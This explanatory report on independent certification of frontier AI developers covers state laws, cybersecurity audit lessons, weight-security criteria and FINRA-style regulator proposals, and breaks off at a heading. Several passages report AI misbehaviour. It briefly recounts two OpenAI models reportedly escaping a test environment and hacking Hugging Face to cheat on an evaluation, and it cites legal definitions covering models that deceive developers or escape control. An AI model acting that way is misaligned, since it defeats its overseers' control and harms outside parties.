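# Third-Party Certification of AI Safety: How Independent Certification Bodies Work, What Cybersecurity Auditing Teaches, and What Powers They Need

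## What a safety certification body does and why one is proposed for AI

A safety certification body decides whether a product, process or company meets a published safety standard, and issues that decision under its own name. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps* (2024) defines certification as an independent body attesting that an organisation, or its staff, systems or products, meets objective requirements. Most people depend on such bodies daily, for example when they eat in a restaurant or screw in a lightbulb.

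No such body oversees frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. During 2026, executives, state legislatures and federal lawmakers proposed many ways to create one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) lists independent audits of particular uses, a market of private assessors who certify models, a single independent or semi-independent testing entity, a government body that approves systems before release, and outside staff who work inside the companies. One recurring proposal is a private or semi-private body that the industry would fund but not govern.

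### The vocabulary

Product assessments are usually classified by the assessor's relation to the product's maker. In a first-party assessment, the maker checks its own product. In a second-party assessment, the customer checks it, as when a hospital tests a model before buying access to it. A third-party assessor is neither the maker nor a user. A laboratory that the maker chose and pays usually still counts as a third party, so a reader can't tell from the words "third-party tested" how much the laboratory stood to lose by finding a fault.

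The terms for the work itself are used even more loosely. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) warned that people often use auditing, evaluation and assurance interchangeably. Strictly, an evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can find and exploit an unknown software flaw. An audit is a systematic examination of whether a company or system meets stated criteria, and it ends in a reasoned opinion. Auditors use evaluations as evidence, along with internal documents, interviews and security records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "auditing" in this broad sense, to mean outside assessment of the safety and security practices of leading AI companies. A developer can fail an audit even if its model does well in every evaluation, for instance because half the staff could copy the model's weights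 (the numbers that training produces, and all a thief would need to run the model) onto a laptop.

Certification is the decision, made after an assessment, that a company or model meets the standard. It lasts until a given date or until something changes. Accreditation is formal recognition that the assessor or certification body is competent and independent enough to do its work.

### Four roles and a desk lamp

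Certification requires someone to write the standard, someone to examine the product, someone to decide whether the evidence is good enough, and someone to supervise the others. For example, a committee of manufacturers, laboratories, safety officials and others maintains UL 153, the standard for portable electric lamps. A manufacturer that wants to sell a desk lamp to American offices sends samples to a laboratory, where engineers leave the lamp on until its temperature levels off and measure how hot the parts get. They also pull on the cord to see whether the wires come loose, and tilt the lamp to see whether it falls over. A reviewer who did not run the tests reads their report and decides whether the manufacturer may print the certifier's mark on the lamp.

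The factory could later switch to a cheaper cord, so inspectors also visit to compare its products with the sample that passed. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety agency, oversees the certifiers. It recognises the laboratories whose certificates count for workplace equipment, audits them, and can withdraw that recognition.

One organisation can fill several of the four roles. Underwriters Laboratories, the "UL" in the lamp standard's name, developed as a single organisation that wrote standards, tested products and certified them. The supervisor must be separate, though, because a certifier has an obvious reason to judge its own tests favourably. In AI, the corresponding parties are the developer, who trains the model; the assessor (called an auditor or verifier in some laws), who gathers the evidence; the certification body, which issues or withdraws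 the certificate; and the supervising agency, a government body that approves the private bodies' rules and can overrule or remove them.

### Why boiler owners and insurers paid for inspection

In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person and injuring several. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts that an inspection by a trained engineer could have revealed the defect, but few boilers were inspected regularly at the time. More than 20 entrepreneurs responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV (short for the German for "technical inspection association"), and TÜV organisations now work on products ranging from cars to medical devices. In Connecticut, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began selling boiler insurance combined with inspections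 in 1866.

The same thing happened with electricity a generation later. Fire insurers sent a young engineer, William Henry Merrill, to inspect the electrical installations at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893. The following year, Merrill used insurers' money to open a small testing laboratory in Chicago, which grew into Underwriters Laboratories (an underwriter is an insurer).

Boiler owners and insurers supported inspection mainly out of self-interest. A boiler failure could destroy the owner's factory, and the insurer would have to pay for the loss, so both wanted an inspector who would find any cracks. Sharing an inspector also cost each firm less than employing its own.

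Koivula and Tlaie propose TÜV as a guide for AI and urge companies to build the institution before the first disaster. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because the AI harms that worry legislators would fall mostly on people with no connection to the developer. Until liability laws assign responsibility for such harms, a developer paying for an inspection has less reason than the brewer had to want a strict one. Koivula and Tlaie want such laws because they expect insurers to struggle with risks that are systemic and global.

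### Developers who judge their own compliance

Frontier developers assess their own models, and several of the leading ones publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how the company measures and limits catastrophic risk. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of such developers, internal teams typically assess first what dangerous things a model can do and then whether its safeguards are sufficient. The Forum says outsiders can support both stages "where appropriate".

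AI developers design, run and grade their own safety tests. The European think tank interface asks how AI models can be exempt from outside assessment when EU law requires it for syringes and boilers. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) states that safety claims about AI systems still rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce or on vendors that companies select.

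California and New York have turned the voluntary frameworks into legal duties. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The two texts share most of their wording (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025; New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

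Both apply their main duties to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Both define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

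A large frontier developer must publish a framework covering ten topics, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous and how it protects unreleased weights. It must follow that framework, review it yearly, and publicly justify any material change within 30 days. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using its models internally, every three months by default.

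| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has grounds to believe, that one occurred |
| Deadline where life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
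| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Duty to undergo an independent audit | None | None |

The last row is where a certification body would come in. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) that the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. A framework must describe the company's approach to using third parties, but neither text obliges the company to use any. No outsider has to confirm that the framework is adequate, that staff followed it, or that the published results are true. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) concludes that enforcement in California will depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General. The maximum penalty for a single violation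 is 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue threshold for the main duties.

In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against model misbehavior that the company's own framework requires for models rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. It was the first model OpenAI had given that rating. OpenAI replied that the safeguards apply only when high cyber risk is combined with an ability to operate independently over long periods, which its tests and internal experts had not found (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. An outside assessor might have been no better at measuring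 autonomy, but could have decided before the release which reading of the framework was binding.

Incident reporting also depends on the developer's judgement. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a secure testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, reportedly to find information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation. Most of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident requires actual harm, such as death or bodily injury. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer is the first to judge whether an escape without casualties meets that description. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to go beyond reporting and require monitoring of models while they are still in development, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI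 asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

California legislators considered requiring independent audits before passing SB 53 without them. SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual third-party audits, according to the law firm ZwillGen. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists that requirement first among the concessions the bill's backers made to opponents.

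*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) nonetheless defends SB 53 as a way to generate evidence in a field that moves too fast for fixed rules. In its account, the state trusts companies to design their own risk management, and public bodies verify what the companies claim. The statute does include that trust, but it provides little verification, since it gives no public office a right to inspect a developer or test a model. The paper accepts that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

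Illinois and California are trying to fill the gap. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California has since passed SB 813 and AB 1405, which WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes as a state-recognised auditing framework. The framework includes independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private assessors that government designates or licenses.

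At the federal level, there is a White House accord, but Desai (2026), who runs a firm that sells AI assessments, sees a "giant loophole" in it (*Schellman CEO*). *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The state laws may not last in their present form, because a federal discussion draft would override state rules on AI-model development for three years (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026).

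### What "industry-funded but governance-independent" means

A certification body is industry-funded but governance-independent if the companies it examines pay for it but have no powers that could influence its findings. Whether a body qualifies depends on the answers to four questions.

- Who pays? The examined companies do, under a formula that somebody else sets and that yields the same sum whether or not the findings please them.
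- Who appoints? People outside the companies choose the governing board and assign the assessor to each case. Company staff may advise, but they lack the votes to carry an appointment.
- Who can dismiss? No company, and no group of companies, can remove a board member, an executive or an assessor, or end an examination halfway through.
- Who can change the findings? The assessor and the certification body alone. A company may correct errors of fact, ask for narrow redactions to protect secrets, and appeal to someone it did not choose.

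In commercial auditing, the company being examined usually chooses and pays its own assessor, an arrangement known as auditee-pays. Because the company can choose a different assessor the next year, it can in effect dismiss one. Koivula and Tlaie would separate payment from selection by having companies pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors.

New York's RAISE Act separates funding from control in another way. It charges large frontier developers a share of the cost of the office that administers the law, but the office reports to the state's Superintendent of Financial Services, and the developers have no say in who runs it. The office is a government body with no duty to examine models, and it has no track record yet.

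### The decisions a designer faces

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) argues that design choices will decide whether a FINRA-style regulator for frontier AI works. This is also true of the alternatives. The choices are easier to make in a certain order because the early ones limit the later ones.

1. What to certify, and against which standard. Mistakes here are hard to repair further down. A New York City law of 2021 requires audits of AI hiring tools, and its scope appears, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology, to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour in any meaningful way.
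2. Which institution should decide: one industry-funded regulator, several competing certifiers, or a government agency.
3. How to collect the industry's money without handing over the power to appoint, dismiss or edit.
4. Who may work as an assessor, and who checks the assessors.
5. How to carry out an assessment, which means settling how much access assessors get, what evidence is enough and what verdicts they can reach.
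6. What gives a verdict force. Customers and insurers may supply some of it. A statute can supply more, within the limits that the US Constitution sets on private bodies with public powers.
7. How to find out whether certified developers are in fact any safer than they would have been without the certificate.

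## Deciding what to certify and against which standard

A certificate for an AI developer could cover how the company works, how one of its models performed in tests, or whether the company obeyed a law and kept its own promises. A developer can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a company with a careful risk committee and complete records might still release a model that helps people build weapons. Cybersecurity assessors have years of experience with all three, and customers regularly conclude more from the results than the assessments support.

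### Certifying how a company works

ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for managing information security, sets requirements for a company's processes. The company works out which information it needs to protect and what could go wrong, chooses security measures, makes named people responsible for them, and checks regularly that they work. It also compares its choices with a list of 93 reference measures, such as staff screening and access control, and justifies any it leaves out. Auditors from a certification body then check that this system exists and that staff use it. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year.

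The company decides which of its parts the system covers, and the certificate states that scope in a line or two. A software company could include its customer support office and leave out the engineers who write the software. Customers who see only the ISO logo on its website will probably assume the certificate covers the whole company, or even the product. Within the scope, management also decides how much risk to accept, even if outsiders would bear most of the loss.

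ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same method to AI. The standard requires an organisation to have an AI policy, clear responsibilities, and procedures for assessing risks and the effects of its systems on individuals and society. Amazon Web Services announced a certificate covering four of its AI services in November 2024. Anthropic announced one in January 2025, issued by Schellman, the assessment firm that Desai runs. Microsoft has one for its 365 Copilot assistant.

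None of these certificates means that an auditor tested whether a model can carry out a cyberattack or deceive its developer. ISO/IEC 42001 has no list of dangerous capabilities and no limit on how dangerous a model may be. An auditor would check that the developer has a procedure for deciding whether to release a model and that staff followed it, but a reckless decision could still pass this check. According to the Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), early drafts of AI management standards focused on how organisations make decisions and left open whether the goal was safety, trustworthiness, efficiency or profit. The group wants governments to set the goal, because it thinks standards committees are the wrong place to decide what society expects of AI developers.

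### Certifying a product as tested

Governments often require a Common Criteria certificate before they buy security products such as firewalls. The vendor writes a document called a security target, which specifies the part of the product to be evaluated and lists what that part does to protect itself and its users. An accredited laboratory follows the vendor's instructions to set the product up in one specific configuration, then tests it against the list. A national authority reviews the laboratory's work.

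Patel (2026), in *SoK*, draws on experience as an evaluator in one of these laboratories. In one example, a security target lists twelve cipher suites (combinations of encryption methods), but the evaluator connects to the device and finds nine. A test like this can show that a vendor's claim is false, which a review of procedures rarely does.

However, the result applies only to one version of the product, in one configuration, and to the functions inside the boundary. If the vendor writes that another company's product handles logins, the laboratory assumes logins are secure. The search for weaknesses is also limited. In the type of evaluation used in the United States, the laboratory looks up publicly known flaws and tests whether an attacker with little time and standard equipment could exploit them. Buyers tend to imagine more thorough testing, with experts spending weeks trying to break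 in. Patel mentions a certified card terminal that researchers defeated by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto a wire inside.

Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, measured how often certified products have known vulnerabilities. Their software compared each product's name, vendor and version with records in the US National Vulnerability Database. It found at least one known vulnerability for 88 of 1,631 active certificates (5.4 per cent) and 274 of 3,725 archived ones (7.4 per cent). About 59 per cent of the vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified, so the laboratory could not have looked them up.

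The other 41 per cent were already public. Some of those products may have had a patch the software could not detect, or the flaw may have been outside the boundary. But one vendor waited until three years after certification to fix three vulnerabilities that had been public before the product was certified.

The true rates are probably higher. The software could link only 684 certificates, or 13 per cent, to any product record in the database, and smart-card makers rarely report flaws there. The researchers checked a sample of 100 certificates by hand and found that 89 per cent of the links were correct. The study had no comparison group of similar uncertified products, so it can't show whether certification made anything safer.

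Janovsky and colleagues also cite anecdotal evidence that vendors draw the boundary narrowly on purpose, because it is easier than fixing flaws. The security documents used to evaluate one network camera included the assumption that attackers could never connect anything to the camera's local network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the network connection, where many attackers would start.

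Certified products also contain other certified products. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) identified about a dozen components that at least a tenth of all certified products rely on. In 2017 researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in a code library on Infineon chips that let attackers work out secret keys from public ones. The sec-certs software linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found 119 others that referred to those 16.

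Estonia's national identity cards used an affected chip. A warning sent to EU members in June 2017 named different products, and the Estonian government did not learn of the problem until September, shortly before local elections in which people could vote online with their cards. Many companies similarly build AI products on the same few models. A certificate for a medical chatbot should therefore name the underlying model and its version, so that hospitals can quickly find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects them.

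### Certifying that a company kept its promises

Many American software and cloud companies show their customers a SOC 2 report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) wrote the standard, and accounting firms carry out the examinations. The company describes its own system and helps set the scope of the examination. Security is compulsory, and the company can choose to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The accountants then give an opinion on the company's controls, which are measures such as requiring a second person to approve every software change. They judge compliance against the company's own stated objectives, according to TechTarget's *SOC 2 System and Organization Controls 2*.

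A type 1 report covers whether the controls were well designed on a single date. A type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of at least three months, and typically six to twelve, according to arc42's *SOC 2*. The Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) lists what a type 2 report contains: the company's description of its system, management's written statement that the description is accurate and the controls worked, the auditor's opinion, and the auditor's tests with their results. The company may leave its subcontractors' controls out of the description, in which case its customers might have no assurance about the data centre that stores their files.

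A SOC 2 audit produces an opinion rather than a certificate. The auditor writes it for readers who already know how the system works, and it can include serious reservations. But the report has become a "badge of trust", according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, and buyers easily conclude that the company has met a fixed level of security. If a payroll company chose only the security category, the auditor gave no opinion on whether it calculates salaries correctly.

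In 2026 anonymous former customers accused Delve, a start-up that sells SOC 2 compliance software, of fabricating audit reports. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, their investigation found that 493 of 494 reports were nearly identical. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) recounts their allegation that conclusions were written before the period under examination had ended. Delve denies the claims, saying that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions and that the materials it supplied were standard templates. If the accusers are right, hundreds of companies gave their customers nearly identical reports, and few of those customers read them closely enough to notice.

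The obvious promises for a frontier developer to have certified are those in its frontier AI framework. Certifying compliance with California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act would be nearly the same, because both laws hold the developer to the framework it wrote. Certification would still be useful, because an assessor could settle disputes over the framework's wording, such as the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, before a model is released.

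But if a certificate depended only on whether a developer kept its promises, developers would have a reason to make their frameworks vaguer and less demanding, since weaker promises are easier to keep. The certification body therefore needs to set minimum requirements, such as the capabilities every developer must test for and the safeguards that a dangerous result must trigger. Standards written for other purposes will not include these requirements. For instance, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026), the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company now offer a certification for AI systems and agents, but it covers business risk.

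### Models that change after the certificate

When a vendor patches a product with a Common Criteria certificate, customers must either install the patch and run an uncertified version, or keep the certified version with its known flaw. Vendors can extend a certificate to cover minor updates, but Patel notes that attackers move faster than certification authorities.

The problem is worse for AI. A developer can change a model's behaviour by retraining it, rewriting its standing instructions, weakening a filter, connecting it to new tools or giving it more computing time per question. By the time an assessor finishes a months-long evaluation, the developer may have replaced the model. Common Criteria testing also depends on lists. If a vendor claims twelve cipher suites, the evaluator tries each one, but nobody can list everything a language model might do. Patel considers it unclear what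 a security requirement for a machine-learning component should specify.

For such reasons, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, recommend certifying processes and continuous monitoring instead of a particular model's results on a particular day. Some evidence suggests that processes matter. Janovsky and colleagues compared the strictness of a product's certification requirements with the severity of the flaws that emerged while the certificate was valid. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is negative if stricter requirements go with milder flaws. The correlation was −0.35 for configuration management, which means tracking exactly which components go into each version of a product, and −0.34 for vulnerability assessment. Requirements about orderly processes therefore predicted severity about as well as requirements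 about looking for flaws.

The same requirements barely correlated with the number of flaws, with every correlation weaker than 0.1. Vendors who choose stricter requirements may also be more careful to begin with, or sell products that are harder to attack.

A process certificate alone is too weak for frontier AI, because a developer could follow all its procedures and still release a dangerous model. Continuous monitoring does not solve this unless somebody decides in advance which results would make the developer lose its certificate. Patel suggests that a scheme for constantly changing software could certify the process that produces each version and then test a sample of the versions, though no workable scheme of this kind exists yet.

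Frontier developers release few enough major models that a certification body could require tests of every one. The body could certify the developer's processes for a fixed period, on the condition that each new model passes specified tests before release. The certificate would list the changes that require new tests, such as retraining, removing a filter, or letting the model run code on machines connected to the internet. For a small change to the model's standing instructions, notifying the assessor might be enough.

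Even a model that never changes must be re-examined periodically, because users find new ways around its safeguards and build better tools for it. Smart card certification already has a similar requirement. When a certified card contains a certified chip, the German and Dutch authorities require a new evaluation of the oldest certificate in the chain every 18 months, according to Janovsky and colleagues.

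The standard also has to keep up with the technology. SOC 2 auditors still work with criteria from 2017, although the AICPA revised the accompanying guidance in 2022. It proposed an update in October 2026 and is accepting comments until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). An AI standard with criteria from 2017 would predate every large language model now in use. The British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, in *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), warned that certification has to survive rapid change while remaining open to improvement. One way to do both is to keep the broad requirements stable, revise the tests every few months, and print the test version on the certificate.

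### A worked example: protecting unreleased weights

Suppose a developer writes in its framework, "Our unreleased model weights are protected from theft." An assessor could not confirm or refute this claim because it does not specify which copies the developer means, who might steal them, or how much protection is enough. To make the claim certifiable, the certification body has to specify a scope, a criterion, the required evidence and a pass mark. The numbers below are illustrative.

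Certification could cover every copy of every unreleased frontier model's weights, from the first version saved during training until release or deletion. This would include fine-tuned and compressed copies, and copies on machines owned by a cloud provider or contractor.

The criterion has to name an attacker. Suppose it is a criminal group that has taken over one researcher's account, or the researcher personally. The criterion could be that this attacker can't remove more than a tenth of a usable copy before the security team stops the transfer. If R is the fastest rate at which data can leave the protected network, T is the time the security team needs to notice and stop a theft, and S is the size of the smallest usable copy, the requirement is

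R × T ≤ 0.1 × S

A model with a trillion parameters, compressed to half a byte per parameter, takes up 500 gigabytes. If the network allows 10 megabytes per second to leave and the security team needs 12 hours to stop a theft, the thief gets 432 gigabytes, or 86 per cent of the model. With a limit of 1 megabyte per second, the thief gets 43 gigabytes, just under 9 per cent, and the developer meets the criterion. A thief might send data slowly enough to avoid attention, so there must also be a limit on how much each account can send over several months. The formula covers only the network, so the criterion must separately require the developer to prevent anyone from carrying the model out on a hard drive.

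The assessor would need at least four kinds of evidence:

- an inventory of all copies, checked against the storage records of the developer and its cloud providers
- a list of every person and program with access, checked against current staff and projects
- six months of records showing that the limits and alarms stayed on
- exercises in which testers with an ordinary researcher's account try to remove a dummy file as large as the model

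To pass, the developer must have no unlisted copies and no unexplained accounts, and must stop the testers in time in every exercise. Five successes would prove little, because a security team that stops only 55 per cent of thefts has a 5 per cent chance of stopping five in a row. Thirty successes in a row would be good evidence that the team stops at least 90 per cent of attempts like these, although real thieves may think of methods that the testers did not.

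This work loses its value if the developer can narrow the scope or the criterion. Each of the following changes looks harmless on a certificate.

| Narrower wording | What the certificate no longer covers |
|---|---|
| "Weights on our production servers" | Every unreleased model, if those are still on research machines |
| "Systems that we operate" | Copies held by cloud providers and contractors |
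| "Final weights" | Versions saved shortly before training ended, which may be almost as capable |
| "Theft by outside attackers" | Theft by employees |
| "As of 1 March" | Any later date, including the day the next model finishes training |

Under the first wording, a developer could truthfully display a certificate for weight security even though no assessor had examined any unreleased models. The certification body should therefore set the scope itself, and define it by what needs protection instead of by department, building or server. It should also print any exclusions next to its mark, because few buyers will look for them in the full report.

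## Choosing the institution: one industry-funded regulator, competing certifiers or a government agency

Once a standard exists, somebody has to decide which developers meet it. American proposals of 2026 would give this job to a single industry-funded regulator, to private certifiers that compete for customers, or to a government agency. People who want a single regulator usually cite FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers.

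### How FINRA regulates brokers

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for its own industry under the supervision of a government agency, in this case the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Every brokerage firm must join FINRA before it may trade securities, and industry fees fund it. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's, according to Mark Thomas (2026) in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*.

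Brokers must join FINRA, so they cannot look for a regulator with more lenient rules, and a broker who dislikes FINRA's rules can only leave the business. By contrast, a company that wants to sell its shares to the public can choose between stock exchanges, which are also SROs and have different rules.

According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors. Public governors may not have a material business relationship with any member firm, while industry governors must have a current or recent association with one. If the 10 industry governors vote together, they need only two public governors for a majority.

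FINRA can't make rules alone. A major change goes out for public comment and then needs the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete parts of them.

FINRA's staff examine member firms and investigate suspected violations. If they found that a broker had put pensioners' savings into risky shares to earn commissions, FINRA could fine the firm, order it to repay the customers, and suspend or permanently ban the broker. The broker could appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

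FINRA's record concerns how brokers behave. FINRA does not test shares and decide which ones are safe enough to sell, so its record is weak evidence of how well a self-regulatory organization would test AI models before release.

### The plans to copy FINRA for AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis published an essay calling for an organisation funded by the AI industry, staffed by technical experts and overseen by the US government (ChinaTechNews.com, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog*, 2026). This "AI Standards Body" would also have a way to slow the industry down if necessary (Constantin, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, 2026).

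The body would decide which models count as frontier models, and design and run safety and security tests for them. Government agencies and national laboratories would help where national security is at stake. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) proposes that developers at first submit their models voluntarily, at least 30 days before release. If the tests proved effective, they could become compulsory for any model distributed in the United States.

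Thirty days is a short time to examine a model that nobody outside the company has seen. The body would need to prepare its tests in advance and would probably need access to earlier versions of the model. It would also need a rule for what happens on day 30 if the results are worrying but inconclusive.

Hassabis wants independent technical experts and representatives of the open-source AI community on the board. Kahn presumes that the developers would have seats too. The number of those seats matters because a board with an industry majority would not be independent.

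The proposal won unusually broad support. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who has generally opposed regulating technology, preferred it to direct government regulation. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, saw the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but wanted a precise plan for making it compulsory. He also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies had met the body's standards.

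Google had published its own version of the FINRA model in June, under the name FARO. Thomas reports that Google, like Hassabis, wants the rules to cover foreign models. Google eventually wants each country to test its own companies' models and recognise other countries' approvals.

Within days of Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. In June, US export controls had led Anthropic to temporarily disable two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI had made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request. Both companies objected. According to the Bloomberg story, carried by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, the plan was meant to reassure the two companies as well as Wall Street firms worried about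 AI-assisted hacking. The AI and financial industries would both help set the safety standards. It was unclear who would fund the regulator, what tests it would require, or what role the SEC would play.

### What became of the administration's plan

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the administration had created an AI regulator. When Bloomberg described Bessent's plan in July, the White House chief of staff was reviewing it and President Trump had not seen it. Officials also circulated a draft executive order for an AI self-regulatory organisation, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

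On 29 September Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence instead. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord covers safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. It is voluntary, but *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal) notes that it leaves room for federal legislation later.

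In October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Bessent and Vice President JD Vance are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). As a former chair of the SEC, Clayton has experience overseeing FINRA. Vinh Nguyen, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, predicted that Clayton would give the six companies implicit approval to form an SRO. Late that month the task force was still shaping the government's relationship with developers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

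The accord encourages the six companies to meet regularly and agree on safety standards. If they did only that, the arrangement would have little in common with FINRA, because any company could leave and no agency would have to approve the standards.

In December the Long-Term Stock Exchange, an existing SRO, asked the SEC to approve AI safety standards that include annual independent examinations and public reporting, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). But an exchange's listing standards apply only to companies that list there, and a developer that dislikes them can list elsewhere.

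### A detailed blueprint

Thomas sets out a design for an AI version of FINRA. Any company with a model trained using at least 10^26 operations would have to join. The supervising agency would update this threshold, because members would be tempted to set it in their own favour. The agency could also designate companies for membership if they had structured themselves to avoid the threshold. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would have no vote.

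In his earlier essay, Thomas gave every member company a seat on the board. He now wants members to elect fewer industry governors, so that no single company can easily push through rules that suit it. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. All governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose new independent governors. Each candidate would need majority support from the industry governors and, separately, from the sitting independent governors. The supervising agency could then veto the choice. Since there would be no governors at first, Congress would have to name the first independent governors or set up a committee to select them.

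Thomas hopes this double approval will produce independent governors the industry respects. But it also gives the industry a veto. On a board with six industry governors and eight independent ones, any three industry governors could block a candidate, because the other three would not be a majority. Within a few years, every independent governor would be someone the developers had found acceptable. A safer version would let industry governors question candidates and publish objections, but not vote.

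The SRO's technical staff would draft the rules, and the supervising agency would have to approve them. The agency could also demand a rule on a particular topic by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the SRO's response was inadequate. Thomas added this power because an SRO might otherwise write one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stop.

A separate enforcement staff would audit developers at every stage, from selecting training data to monitoring models after release. Models would need to pass safety evaluations even if the developer used them only internally. Developers would also appoint safety officers, who might need a licence from the SRO to sign off on evaluations. An officer who approved a misleading evaluation could then lose the licence and be unable to do the same job at another developer.

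Thomas considered several agencies for supervisor. The SEC knows how to oversee SROs but lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. He would build the supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that already evaluates frontier models.

### Would the members capture it?

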